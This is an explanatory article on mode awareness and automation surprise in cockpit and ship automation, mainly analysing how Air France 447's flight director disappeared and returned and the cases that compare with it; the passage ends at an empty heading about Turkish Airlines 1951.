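# Mode awareness and automation surprise: judging automated guidance that disappears and returns

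## What modes, flight directors and automation surprise are

Mode awareness is an overseer's understanding of which state an automated system is in, what the system will do in that state and what would make it change state. The overseer is a person who supervises the system and can accept, correct or override what it does. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight, and drivers do it on a smaller scale when they use cruise control. Researchers call this arrangement supervisory control. The person chooses the goals and settings and stays responsible for the result, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work.

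The overseer's job gets harder when a system's guidance disappears and later returns, perhaps with a different goal. This happened several times in the last minutes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. The guidance came from a flight director, a cockpit function that uses two crossbars on the main display to show the pilot how to pitch and roll the aircraft. When the bars return, the pilot learns that the function is working again, but not whether to follow them.

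### Two mode errors

On many cars, one cruise-control button does two jobs. While the system is holding a speed, pressing the button raises that speed slightly. After the driver touches the brake, the system goes into standby with the old speed stored, and pressing the same button makes the car accelerate back to it. Suppose a driver leaves the motorway at 110 km/h, slows to 60, and mistakenly thinks she has reset the system to hold 60. If she presses the button to gain a couple of km/h, the car will start accelerating to 110.

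Nadine Sarter and David Woods, human-factors researchers then at Ohio State University, describe the same trap in an airliner in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). Pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through a single display, and the computer interprets the number according to the active display mode. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken aloud, but they look almost the same on that display. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who wants that angle but gets 2,500 feet per minute descends about four times as fast as intended.

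Both are mode errors, which are actions that suit the mode the person believes is active but not the one that is. The psychologist Donald Norman included the mode error in his 1981 classification of slips. Sarter and Woods quote his later recipe for producing such errors, which is to have people do something "one way in one mode and another way in another mode". *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats the error as a joint breakdown. It requires both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a device that gives one input several meanings, so neither "pilot error" nor "machine failure" describes it well.

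### Modes that change by themselves

A mode is a state in which an automated system pursues a given goal by given rules. Holding 10,000 feet is one mode of an airliner's guidance, and climbing at a set rate is another. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a mode more loosely, as a configuration that corresponds to one behaviour or a set of them. This definition comes from *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the FAA's advice to manufacturers on getting their designs certified.

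Early research on mode errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, which did nothing until somebody pressed a key, so a user who had lost track of the mode could do harm only by acting. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) argued that highly autonomous systems had created new kinds of mode problem and that the concept of mode error needed widening.

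According to their 1993 manuscript of the same paper, early automation had few modes, showed them in one place and switched between them only when the operator told it to. By the early 1990s, a flight management system (the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing) offered at least five ways of changing altitude, and its mode indications were spread across several displays. The system could also switch modes without an immediate instruction, for instance on reaching a target altitude or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration.

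An indirect mode change is one the system makes without a direct command from the person overseeing it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace such changes to the system's interpretation of pilot inputs, its internal logic and the conditions it senses. The FAA calls one variety mode reversion, in which the system returns to an earlier or default mode. Its circular adds that crews may not expect this because they did not request it.

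The pilot's own input can set off an indirect change, as in the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. In a mode called open descent, the engines go to idle, the computer holds the selected speed by lowering the nose, and it ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. Sarter and Woods list three ways into this mode:

- pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude;
- pulling the speed knob while the aircraft is in a mode called expedite;
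- selecting a lower altitude while the system is already levelling off at the previous one.

In Sarter and Woods's account of the Bangalore crash, the pilot unintentionally triggered open descent by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer from the pilot's actions that he did not know he was within 200 feet of the target, and it is hard to think of a better explanation.

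Once a system can do this, its overseer can make a mistake by doing nothing, and so must follow the machine continuously. Sarter and Woods used the term mode awareness for this demand, and their definition includes anticipating the machine's behavior as well as tracking it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, similarly divides the failures into misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and being unable to predict what will happen next.

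### What the parts of the cockpit do

The autopilot flies the aircraft by moving its control surfaces, and autothrust sets engine power. The flight director only displays guidance. Its crossbars show a pilot flying by hand the pitch and roll that the guidance computer has calculated for the active mode, and they form a centred cross when the aircraft is following that guidance. The FAA groups the three functions as the flight guidance system. It also recommends that a flight director that comes on while the autopilot is flying should adopt the autopilot's current modes and targets, so that the bars match what the autopilot is doing.

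The mode annunciator, a strip on the main flight display, shows the names of the active modes. The cues are modest. In a NASA diagram reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), they are lamps on a control panel and green and white text. On Garmin equipment, according to the company's guide *Flight Director Modes*, white marks an armed mode, which will take over when its conditions are met, and green marks an active one. When an armed mode takes over automatically, its name moves to the active field and appears in inverse green and black for ten seconds. A pilot who looks away for those ten seconds misses the highlighting and afterwards sees only a small word in ordinary green.

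A function can also be on while its output is not visible. The FAA calls a flight director "selected" when the pilot has turned it on, and "engaged" only while it is also displaying its cues. In Airbus usage, the A330's flight director stays "engaged", with its button lit, even when the bars have disappeared. The safest course is to ask both whether the function is on and whether its guidance is visible.

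The distinction hardly matters for an autopilot, because US rules require a warning that the crew can both see and hear when it disengages. Flight director bars can disappear for several reasons, including invalid guidance, so the FAA says their absence alone is not enough to show the crew that somebody has turned the function off. Re-engagement, the return of an automatic function to use, can likewise happen with or without action by the person overseeing it. On the A330, the bars return automatically once the computers have enough consistent data, but the autopilot stays off until a pilot presses its button.

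### How crews find out

Automation surprise occurs when the person overseeing a system finds it behaving in a way they did not expect. Earl Wiener, an early researcher of cockpit automation, used to say that the three most common questions on a highly automated flight deck were what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth, about how the crew had got into that mode, and made it the title of their paper.

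Woods and Sarter describe an automation surprise as starting with a mode error or an indirect mode change, which creates a gap between what the crew think the system is set up to do and what it will do. The gap can last a long time without any visible effect, until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down or passes through an altitude at which it should have levelled off. Their main observation is that crews generally detect the problem from this behaviour, and seldom from the displays that show the state of the automation. By then there may not be enough time to recover.

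They hedge the observation ("it seems"), and there is reason for caution because their evidence includes incident reports and pilots' recollections as well as simulator sessions. A pilot who spots a wrong mode on the annunciator and corrects it at once has little to report, so such catches are probably more common than the record suggests.

Still, the mechanism is plausible. Pilots do not watch the annunciator continuously, and for long stretches they do not need to. They look at it when they expect a change. They often do not expect an indirect mode change, so the display is least likely to help when they most need it. Woods and Sarter collected a similar remark from a cockpit user: "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." They consider the risk of surprise greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and feedback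 about its present and future behaviour is weak.

Automation surprise differs from startle, which is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. An alarm can startle a pilot who understands exactly what it means. Automation surprise can develop slowly and without any noise, as when a pilot notices the altimeter still moving after it should have stopped. An autopilot that disconnects with a loud warning can cause both at once, but they need different remedies, because startle passes in moments while a misunderstanding of the system lasts until somebody corrects it.

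### Three questions about guidance

Before following guidance, an overseer needs to know whether the data behind it are correct (input validity), what target it is currently set to reach, such as a particular altitude or climb rate (the active target), and whether that target suits the present situation (suitability).

If a flight director is set to hold a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, for example, and the aircraft climbs more slowly than that, the horizontal bar moves up. The pilot then raises the nose until the bar is centred again.

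Input validity is whether the measurements the aircraft's computers rely on, such as altitude, vertical speed and airspeed, can be trusted. Ice in the sensors can make the measured airspeeds wrong or inconsistent with each other, which is called unreliable airspeed. The same fault can disturb the indicated altitude and vertical speed for a while. The FAA recommends that the flight director's cues disappear when the system determines that its guidance is invalid. Visible cues therefore mean that the system has found no disqualifying fault, though one may still exist.

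The flight director bars do not show which target is active. A bar above centre means "raise the nose" whether the target is to regain 35,000 feet or to keep climbing past it at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who remembers an altitude mode from a minute ago and does not reread the annunciator can follow the bar toward a target nobody chose.

Suitability is the hardest of the three, because the answer lies outside the guidance system. Suppose the aircraft is heavy and high, flying at a true airspeed of 240 metres per second (about 467 knots), and that at full available thrust it can sustain a climb of only 300 feet per minute. The other 1,200 feet per minute, roughly 6.1 metres per second, has to come out of its speed. If *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *V* the true airspeed, the loss of speed per second is

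*g* × (climb demanded − climb sustainable) ÷ *V* = 9.8 × 6.1 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.25 metres per second, every second.

That comes to about 29 knots in the first minute. Unless the flight director has low-speed protection, the bar keeps commanding more nose-up pitch as the aircraft slows toward a stall, where the wing can no longer produce enough lift. Following the bar is then a mistake, even if every measurement is accurate and the pilot knows the target exactly. The FAA also does not require a flight director to correct for extreme pitch or bank, or for flight beyond the aircraft's normal limits, unless its designers intended it to.

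Mode awareness mostly helps pilots know which target is active. They need to know this to judge whether the target is suitable, but they also need to know the aircraft's speed, height and thrust.

Mode awareness also differs from trust in automation, which is a general willingness to rely on it. Pilots can read the mode correctly or misread it whether or not they trust the automation. Researchers can learn about trust by asking people, but they need to check a claim to know the mode against what the system was actually doing. Sarter and Woods warn against relying on pilots' ratings of their own awareness, because participants often recognised their mistakes only after watching a replay of their behaviour alongside the true state of affairs.

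Trust becomes a separate problem when it turns into automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence. A pilot with this bias might read the annunciator correctly, know that the bars are commanding a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, and never check the airspeed.

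## Air France 447: a flight director that disappeared and returned

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Most of the public evidence about its last minutes comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The BEA worked from two flight recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

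Shortly after two in the morning (all times are UTC), the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The monitoring pilot, in the left seat, had 4,479 hours. They were at 35,000 feet on autopilot, near the top of a layer of cloud, and the pilot flying had talked several times about climbing above it. The air was warmer than forecast, which lowered the altitude the aircraft could comfortably reach, so they did not climb.

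### The last four and a half minutes

An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, tubes that point forward into the airflow. The A330 has three, and each supplies a separate speed calculation. At about 2:10:04 the measured speeds began to drop and no longer matched, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 with a loud warning. About three seconds later, automatic thrust control disengaged and the flight director bars disappeared. The flight control computers meanwhile switched to back-up rules called alternate law, under which they no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

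The false speeds produced other false readings. On this aircraft model, the computers use the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) to correct the measured altitude, so when the indicated speed dropped sharply, the displayed altitude fell by about 330 feet, although the aircraft had not descended by that much. The pilot flying may also have seen an indicated descent of roughly 600 feet per minute.

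He said "I have the controls". The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he countered the roll with large sideways inputs while also pulling the nose up. In the BEA's simulation, an aircraft left alone at that point rolls gradually to the left and barely changes its pitch or altitude. With his inputs, the nose rose as high as 11 degrees, a stall warning sounded in two short bursts, and by 2:10:23 the aircraft was climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute. No airliner can sustain that climb at that height on engine thrust alone, so the aircraft was losing speed quickly.

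The monitoring pilot had noticed that the airspeeds were wrong and was reading out failure messages. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not the cause. He then saw the climb on the instruments ("according to all three you're climbing") and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose a little, which slowed the climb but did not stop it.

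At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning came on again and this time kept sounding. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept making nose-up inputs. A few seconds later, disturbed airflow over the wings was probably shaking the airframe hard. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall. When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, it was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute, and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was above 40 degrees. The BEA judged that the crew never understood they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

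### When the bars were visible

The flight data recorder logged whether the crossbars were displayed. The left and right bars appeared and disappeared so nearly together that the BEA could rule out a pilot pressing the buttons. Nobody switched the flight director off, and the bars came back six times by themselves. The first three columns below follow the BEA's table, and the last adds events from elsewhere in its report.

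| Time | Crossbars | Vertical mode and target | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2:10:08 | Shown | Hold cruise altitude | Autopilot off at 2:10:05 |
| 2:10:08–17 | Absent | – | Nose rising, two short stall warnings |
| 2:10:17–21 | Shown | Capture cruise altitude | Monitoring pilot starts reading failure messages |
| 2:10:21–26 | Absent | – | Climb of about 6,000 ft/min at 2:10:23 |
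| 2:10:26–36 | Shown | Climb at 6,000 ft/min | Monitoring pilot asks for a descent |
| 2:10:36–42 | Absent | – | Left airspeed display correct again, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:42–43 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | |
| 2:10:43–47 | Absent | – | Airspeeds 1 and 2 both correct by 2:10:46 |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | Continuous stall warning from 2:10:51 |
| 2:11:40–2:12:52 | Absent | – | Captain returns, aircraft falling |
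| 2:12:52–58 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | Aircraft still stalled and falling |
| 2:12:58–2:13:57 | Absent | – | |
| 2:13:57–58 | Shown | Not recorded | |
| 2:13:58 to the end | Absent | – | Impact at 2:14:28 |

The lateral mode was heading wherever the table gives one, so the vertical bar's purpose stayed the same and only the horizontal bar's changed. In the 39 seconds after the bars first disappeared, they were visible for a total of about 15 seconds, in three spells and with three different vertical targets. They then stayed on for 53 seconds, and the stall warning sounded for 49 of those.

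### Where the targets came from

Two guidance computers calculate the position of the bars. They need at least two of the aircraft's three air data systems, and two of its three inertial systems, to appear valid. They check this by comparing each system's values with those of the other two and rejecting any that differ too much. If both computers lose their inputs, the bars disappear and a red flag appears on the pilots' displays. Once two systems have agreed again for about a second, the flag disappears and the bars return, unless someone has switched off the flight director.

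According to the BEA's description of the system, when the flight director disappears and then returns, its active modes are heading and vertical speed. This is why guidance that had been to hold an altitude came back as guidance to climb at a set rate. The mode change was indirect because neither pilot had selected it.

The return at 2:10:17 does not fit this description, because the mode was then altitude capture, which brings the aircraft to a chosen altitude and levels it off. Presumably the aircraft was still close enough to 35,000 feet for this mode to engage. A pilot who checked the annunciator at that moment would have seen that the flight director was still guiding the aircraft to its cruising altitude, but nine seconds later it no longer was.

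It is very unlikely that either pilot chose a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The number matches the aircraft's actual rate of climb three seconds before the bars reappeared, so the computers probably took the aircraft's rate of climb at the time as the new target. If so, the bars then showed the pilot his own unintended climb as the target.

The later target of 1,400 feet per minute initially fits this explanation, since the pilot flying had lowered the nose by then and the climb had slowed. But the target was still 1,400 at 2:12:52, when the aircraft was falling at thousands of feet per minute, so it cannot have been newly copied from the aircraft's vertical speed. The computers seem to have kept the old value while the bars were gone for more than a minute, so the guidance then displayed was based on a climb rate from before the stall.

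A target of this kind can also produce misleadingly sensible guidance. At 2:10:26 the bar commanded nose-down, and the pilot flying lowered the nose. The bar probably did so because the climb had overshot 6,000 feet per minute (the BEA gives a peak of about 7,000), so it was commanding a slightly slower climb. The monitoring pilot was asking for a descent at about the same time, so his instructions and the bar agreed for a few seconds. As the nose came down and the climb slowed, the bar began to command nose-up again while the monitoring pilot still wanted to descend. Anyone who took the bar for altitude guidance would have had no obvious explanation for the change.

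### Correct airspeeds and a bad target

The bars that showed between 2:10:26 and 2:10:36 were probably based on bad data. The airspeed on the left display was wrong until about 2:10:36, and the standby instrument, which shares its probe with the third air data system, was wrong for longer. Any two of the three systems include the left or the third, so if the guidance computers were accepting two speeds, at least one was false. This can happen because the computers test whether speeds agree, and probes that ice up together can give similar wrong readings. The bars also vanished at about the moment the left speed recovered, as they would if the corrected speed no longer matched a wrong one.

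The bars that returned at 2:10:47 had a better basis. The BEA established that airspeeds 1 and 2 were both correct, and practically the same, from 2:10:46 at the latest. Allowing a second for confirmation, the bars came back when they were designed to, and an engineer checking the inputs at that moment would have found no reason to withhold the guidance.

The target was still wrong. The flight management system calculates a recommended maximum altitude, which in the BEA's reconstruction was between about 37,200 and 37,600 feet in the minutes before the accident. This altitude has a margin built in, which includes the ability to still climb at 300 feet per minute there, at normal climb thrust and a normal speed. When the long spell of guidance began, the aircraft was already near that altitude and had lost more than 50 knots since the autopilot disconnected, yet the flight director's target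 was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Within about nine seconds of the stall warning, the aircraft had climbed past the altitude at which its engines could hold it level. After that, only a descent could bring it back to safe flight, so any climb target was wrong.

The pilot flying was badly placed to see this, partly because the monitoring pilot, trying to help, had turned a selector so that the right-hand display took its airspeed from the third system, which was still iced. The second system was about to recover. As a result, the bars in front of the pilot flying used correct airspeeds while the airspeed shown beside them was false. It stayed false until about 15 seconds after the stall warning began, when the display came back with a correct 185 knots.

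His speed trend arrow was misleading as well. The arrow shows what the airspeed will be in ten seconds if the current acceleration continues. When a blocked probe clears, the measured speed jumps, and the computer treats the jump as acceleration. The BEA calculates that the arrow probably pointed towards higher speed around the time the stall warning started, although the aircraft was slowing down.

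### Why the return may have been persuasive

The BEA gives three reasons for thinking it probably mattered that the flight director bars came back by themselves, while the autopilot and automatic thrust needed a pilot to re-engage them.

Flight director bars that disappear and reappear gain credibility. If they disappear when the data are bad, a pilot can reasonably take their return to mean that the data are good. At 2:10:47 that inference would have been correct. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that the bars were also pointing towards a safe flight path, because the computers had not checked that.

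The BEA suggests that the position and colour of the bars could also have influenced the pilot's reaction to the stall warning. The bars are green and sit in the centre of the main display, where a pilot flying by hand in cloud has to look to keep the wings level. The stall warning had no visual counterpart on the airspeed scale because the computers had lost the limit speeds needed to draw it. It also competed with other sounds, including an altitude alert that had been ringing for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

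The remaining reason is that only the annunciator showed that the mode had changed from altitude to vertical speed, and the annunciator is difficult to read for a pilot struggling to control the aircraft. Neither pilot called out a mode change at any point.

The credibility argument holds only if the pilot noticed the bars disappear and return, and the BEA writes elsewhere that it is not sure the crew did. The other two arguments hold either way. The one about the mode may be stronger if the pilot missed the gaps, since a pilot who believes the bars have been there all along has no reason to reread the annunciator.

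Air France's manuals said that checking the annunciator was essential and that only watching speed, altitude and the other basic parameters could guarantee the flight path. But they also said that when the flight directors are in use, "the FD orders must be followed", and that a pilot who chooses not to follow them should have them switched off. Following displayed bars was therefore normal practice. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was the safeguard because it includes switching the flight directors off, but neither copilot called for it.

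Air France had split that procedure into an emergency manoeuvre, which crews were to do from memory if the situation was dangerous, and a longer checklist. A crew that judged the situation safe enough to skip the manoeuvre would find no reminder in the checklist to switch off the automatic systems. The copilots had practised the manoeuvre in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many failure messages they got over the Atlantic.

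### Did the pilot follow the bars?

The aviation news outlet AIN put the strongest version of the story in its headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*. The article also notes that investigators had to "rebuild" the flight director's behaviour because the recorder had not captured it.

The BEA is less definite, and its report is not quite consistent. In its analysis of the stall, it writes that the pilot flying "likely attempted to track this crossbar" without having taken in the change of mode, perhaps believing that the crossbar would keep him at the cruising altitude. In its recommendations, it writes that it is "not sure" the crew followed the flight director while the stall warning was active. In its list of causes, it gives the flight director as one of six possible reasons why the crew did not take the stall warning into account,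 since the flight director's indications may have led them to believe their actions were appropriate.

Part of the uncertainty arises because the flight recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not where they were on the display. The BEA calculated their positions from the known modes and the recorded flight data, but it also needed the second airspeed, which the recorder did not store. The investigators worked out two possible histories for the probe that supplied this airspeed, one with the shortest possible blockage and one with the longest, and could not say which was more likely. For the bars' appearances at 2:10:17 and 2:10:26, they could establish only the maximum position of the horizontal bar. The calculation is better for the long appearance from 2:10:47, when the second airspeed was known. The BEA has since asked regulators to require recorders to store the bars' positions.

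That long display also provides the best evidence that the pilot flying followed the flight director's commands. At 2:10:47 the horizontal bar commanded slightly more nose-up. He made a nose-up input, and four seconds later the stall warning sounded. In the following seconds, the aircraft's pitch stayed close to the commanded pitch, even as the bar moved. This could be a coincidence, but a somewhat unlikely one.

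The rest of the timeline fits less well:

- When the pilot flying pulled the aircraft into its climb, the bars were mostly absent. They were visible for only 4 of the 15 seconds before 2:10:23, and their goal in those 4 seconds was still the cruising altitude.
- During the long display, the aircraft symbol was on average slightly above the bar. He was holding the nose higher than the bar asked, so the bar cannot account for all of his nose-up input.
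- After the bars vanished at 2:11:40 he held the stick nose-up, and fully to the left, for about 30 seconds. The bars did not return until 2:12:52.

Two nose-up inputs near the end of the flight do little to support the case against the flight director. The BEA found that they lasted from 2:12:52 to 2:12:57 and from 2:13:52 to 2:14:02, and the bars briefly returned during both. But the stall warning also restarted in those intervals, and the BEA thinks the pilot was reacting to that. Below 60 knots the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stops, so pushing the nose down could set the warning off and pulling it up could silence it. The second input also began five seconds before the bars came back.

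The BEA has several other explanations for the nose-up inputs. For the abrupt first pull it points to startle, a lack of practice in hand-flying at high altitude, and perhaps an attempt to regain the 300 feet that the instruments falsely showed as lost. It finds the persistence of the inputs harder to explain. It could exclude, with reasonable certainty, a badly adjusted seat, and the recorder showed no sign that he pulled back whenever he moved the stick sideways. The remaining candidates are:

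- the roll, the airspeed or the failure messages absorbed his attention;
- he was carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted before the autopilot disconnected;
- the clear sky just above the cloud layer attracted him;
- he had no mental capacity left for flying the aircraft while trying to make sense of the situation;
- turbulence disguised how the aircraft was responding to him.

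He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, which would have led him to raise the nose whatever the flight director bars showed. The failure messages gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could encourage a pilot to raise the nose as a precaution. He reduced thrust seconds before the stall warning, and about a minute later said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He had learned in training that shaking could be a sign of excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only on the approach to a stall.

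The pilot may also have remembered that the stall procedure for take-off prescribes a nose-up pitch of 12.5 degrees. The BEA notes that the flight director could have prompted him to hold about the same attitude, and speculates that this agreement between the remembered figure and the displayed guidance was one of the few things that made sense to him. He never mentioned the figure aloud, so nobody can check this.

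On balance, the flight director did not start the climb. It may well have helped to prolong it from 2:10:47, by indicating to a pilot who was already pulling up that this was correct. This claim is close to the wording in the BEA's list of causes and needs much less evidence than the headline does. It would also partly explain why he disregarded the stall warning, because the correct response was to lower the nose and the bars did not indicate that. The return of the bars is clearly not enough to cause a crash, since they also came back in all thirteen earlier airspeed failures that the BEA studied and those aircraft stayed within safe limits.

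### The criminal case

A BEA investigation is meant to improve safety and does not assign blame. The French courts considered blame separately, and their verdict has changed once. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. The judges found imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). The companies' civil liability was acknowledged at that stage, according to Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026).

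The prosecutors had asked for the acquittal in 2023 and then appealed against it. At the appeal trial, which ran from September to December 2025, they called for Airbus and Air France to be convicted. They argued that Airbus had underestimated how serious the Pitot probe failures were and had not told airline crews enough about them. They said Air France had not trained its pilots in the procedure for iced probes or properly informed them how to detect the icing.

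On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and ordered each to pay €225,000, the maximum fine. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this view, the pilots' mistakes were among the consequences of the companies' failures and did not break the link between those failures and the deaths. Airbus had stressed the crew's erratic behaviour in its defence.

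The convictions are not final. Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

AP's account of the case covers the probes, the information given to airlines and crews, and pilot training, but does not mention the flight director. A lawyer for the victims' families told AFP that the judgment is very technical and more than 400 pages long, so it may discuss the flight director's crossbars. The court's conclusion, as reported, does not depend on whether the pilot followed them. If the companies' failures left the crew unprepared and unable to interpret their instruments, those failures are still a cause of the crash whether he was following the crossbars, trying to escape an imagined overspeed or just pulling back in alarm.

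## What other accidents, incidents and pilot surveys show

Flight 447 was one of many airliners to lose reliable airspeeds in cruise. The BEA studied thirteen other cases on the A330 and the closely related A340 for which it had both recorded data and a crew report. The aircraft came from five airlines, including Air France, and were flying between 34,000 and 39,000 feet in cloud and turbulence. The autopilot disconnected by itself every time. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed lasted three minutes and twenty seconds, compared with about a minute on flight 447.

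### Thirteen airspeed failures that ended safely

Much as they did over the Atlantic, the flight director bars disappeared on one or both sides when the autopilot disconnected, and later came back. The BEA writes that they came back in all thirteen cases, but it also lists two in which they never disappeared, so eleven is the safer count. In some cases they returned just as two of the airspeeds recovered to nearly the same value.

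Seven of the crews re-engaged an autopilot during the event, two of them while two airspeed readings agreed but were wrong. The BEA is concerned that returning bars may prompt a crew to re-engage the autopilot quickly. If both readings are too low, the autopilot can move the control surfaces in ways that do not suit the aircraft's real speed.

No crew applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, as far as the recordings and the crews' accounts show. No crew seems to have switched off the flight directors, and none tried to set the five-degree pitch attitude that the BEA looked for. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.

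The BEA also compared statements from crews in seventeen similar events, two of which were among the thirteen. Few of these crews had called for the procedure either. Some said it was hard to choose a procedure because so many warnings were displayed. Others saw no point in the "unreliable airspeed" procedure because they were already sure their airspeed was unreliable.

The stall warning sounded in nine of the thirteen cases. Many pilots in the larger group said it surprised them, and they tended to think it was inconsistent with the rest of the situation. The warning was probably working correctly, since the BEA can explain every activation by turbulence at cruising speed combined with the back-up control rules. Only one activation followed a distinct control input by a pilot. Five crews deliberately descended after a warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. The others stayed near their cruising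 altitude and came to no harm, presumably because a gust sets off the warning only briefly. It would be unfortunate if pilots told each other that the warning can be ignored, because on flight 447 it sounded when the aircraft really was about to stall.

These crews had much the same failure, saw similar bars, often got the same warning, and did not follow the procedure. The difference was that they kept the aircraft roughly level or descended. Apart from the deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

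This may also explain why the returning bars caused no harm. On flight 447, the flight director seems to have taken the aircraft's current rate of climb as its target when it returned. If it did the same on the other flights, bars that returned in level flight would have directed the pilot to stay level, and the pilot could have followed them safely without reading the mode. The BEA's summary does not give the modes or targets, so this is a guess. If it is right, the danger from returning bars depends on how violently the pilot has already reacted.

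Another case shows that pilots can react violently without crashing. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down hard. Over four minutes, the pitch reached 13 degrees nose-up, and the load on the aircraft swung between almost twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero, when loose objects float. Yet the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The crew's first reaction resembled that of the pilot flying on flight 447, but they treated the stall warning as real.

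The thirteen cases can't be used to estimate how often an airspeed failure leads to a crash. The BEA left out the TAM flight because there was no crew report, and crews killed in a crash can't file reports, so a flight nearly had to end safely to be included. Even a random sample of thirteen would be too small to estimate the risk well. If one such failure in five ended in a crash, a sample of that size would still contain no crashes about 5% of the time. The cases do show that crews can survive without working out what has gone wrong.

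### The Royal Majesty and a position nobody checked

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the following evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The main account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

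About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came apart, according to a letter from the NTSB (1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west.

The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps like those of a wristwatch alarm. It then displayed the abbreviations SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. It could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The abbreviations should have stayed on the screen for the remaining 33 hours of the voyage. All the watch officers said afterwards that they had not seen SOL or DR on the screen, although they knew what the abbreviations meant.

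The autopilot could have detected the fault in two ways. The receiver marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check for this mark. Its designers had expected a receiver that identified itself as GPS to send satellite positions or leave the fields empty. The autopilot also did its own dead reckoning and was supposed to sound a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from its own by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now dead reckoning too, presumably from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions agreed. Similarly, when airspeed probes ice up together, their readings can be wrong but still agree, so comparing them does not reveal the fault.

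The officers had some reason to expect a fault to be more obvious. When the GPS had failed before, for a few minutes at a time, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's position alarm usually sounded. They called this "chopping" and had learned to deal with it. This time the map stayed steady and showed the ship on its intended track.

At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, which seemed to confirm that the ship was on track. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, and it was probably a different one about 15 miles from the buoy he expected. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had because, he explained, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, several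 high red lights and finally blue and white water dead ahead, but he did not act on any of these reports.

The Royal Majesty's officers failed on input validity, one of the three questions about guidance. They had selected the right route, the autopilot was following it, and following it would have been safe if the GPS position had been correct. A Loran-C receiver on the bridge, which uses radio stations on land, gave the correct position. The autopilot could not compare the two positions, and the officers plotted their hourly positions from GPS alone.

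The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to accept, because the error built up to 17 miles over about 33 and a half hours, or roughly half a mile per hour. At a steady rate, it would already have been about 14 miles at 17:00. He may have remembered his usual routine rather than what he did that afternoon. Investigators can check such a memory only against an independent record.

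### Turkish Airlines 1951 and one label for two modes

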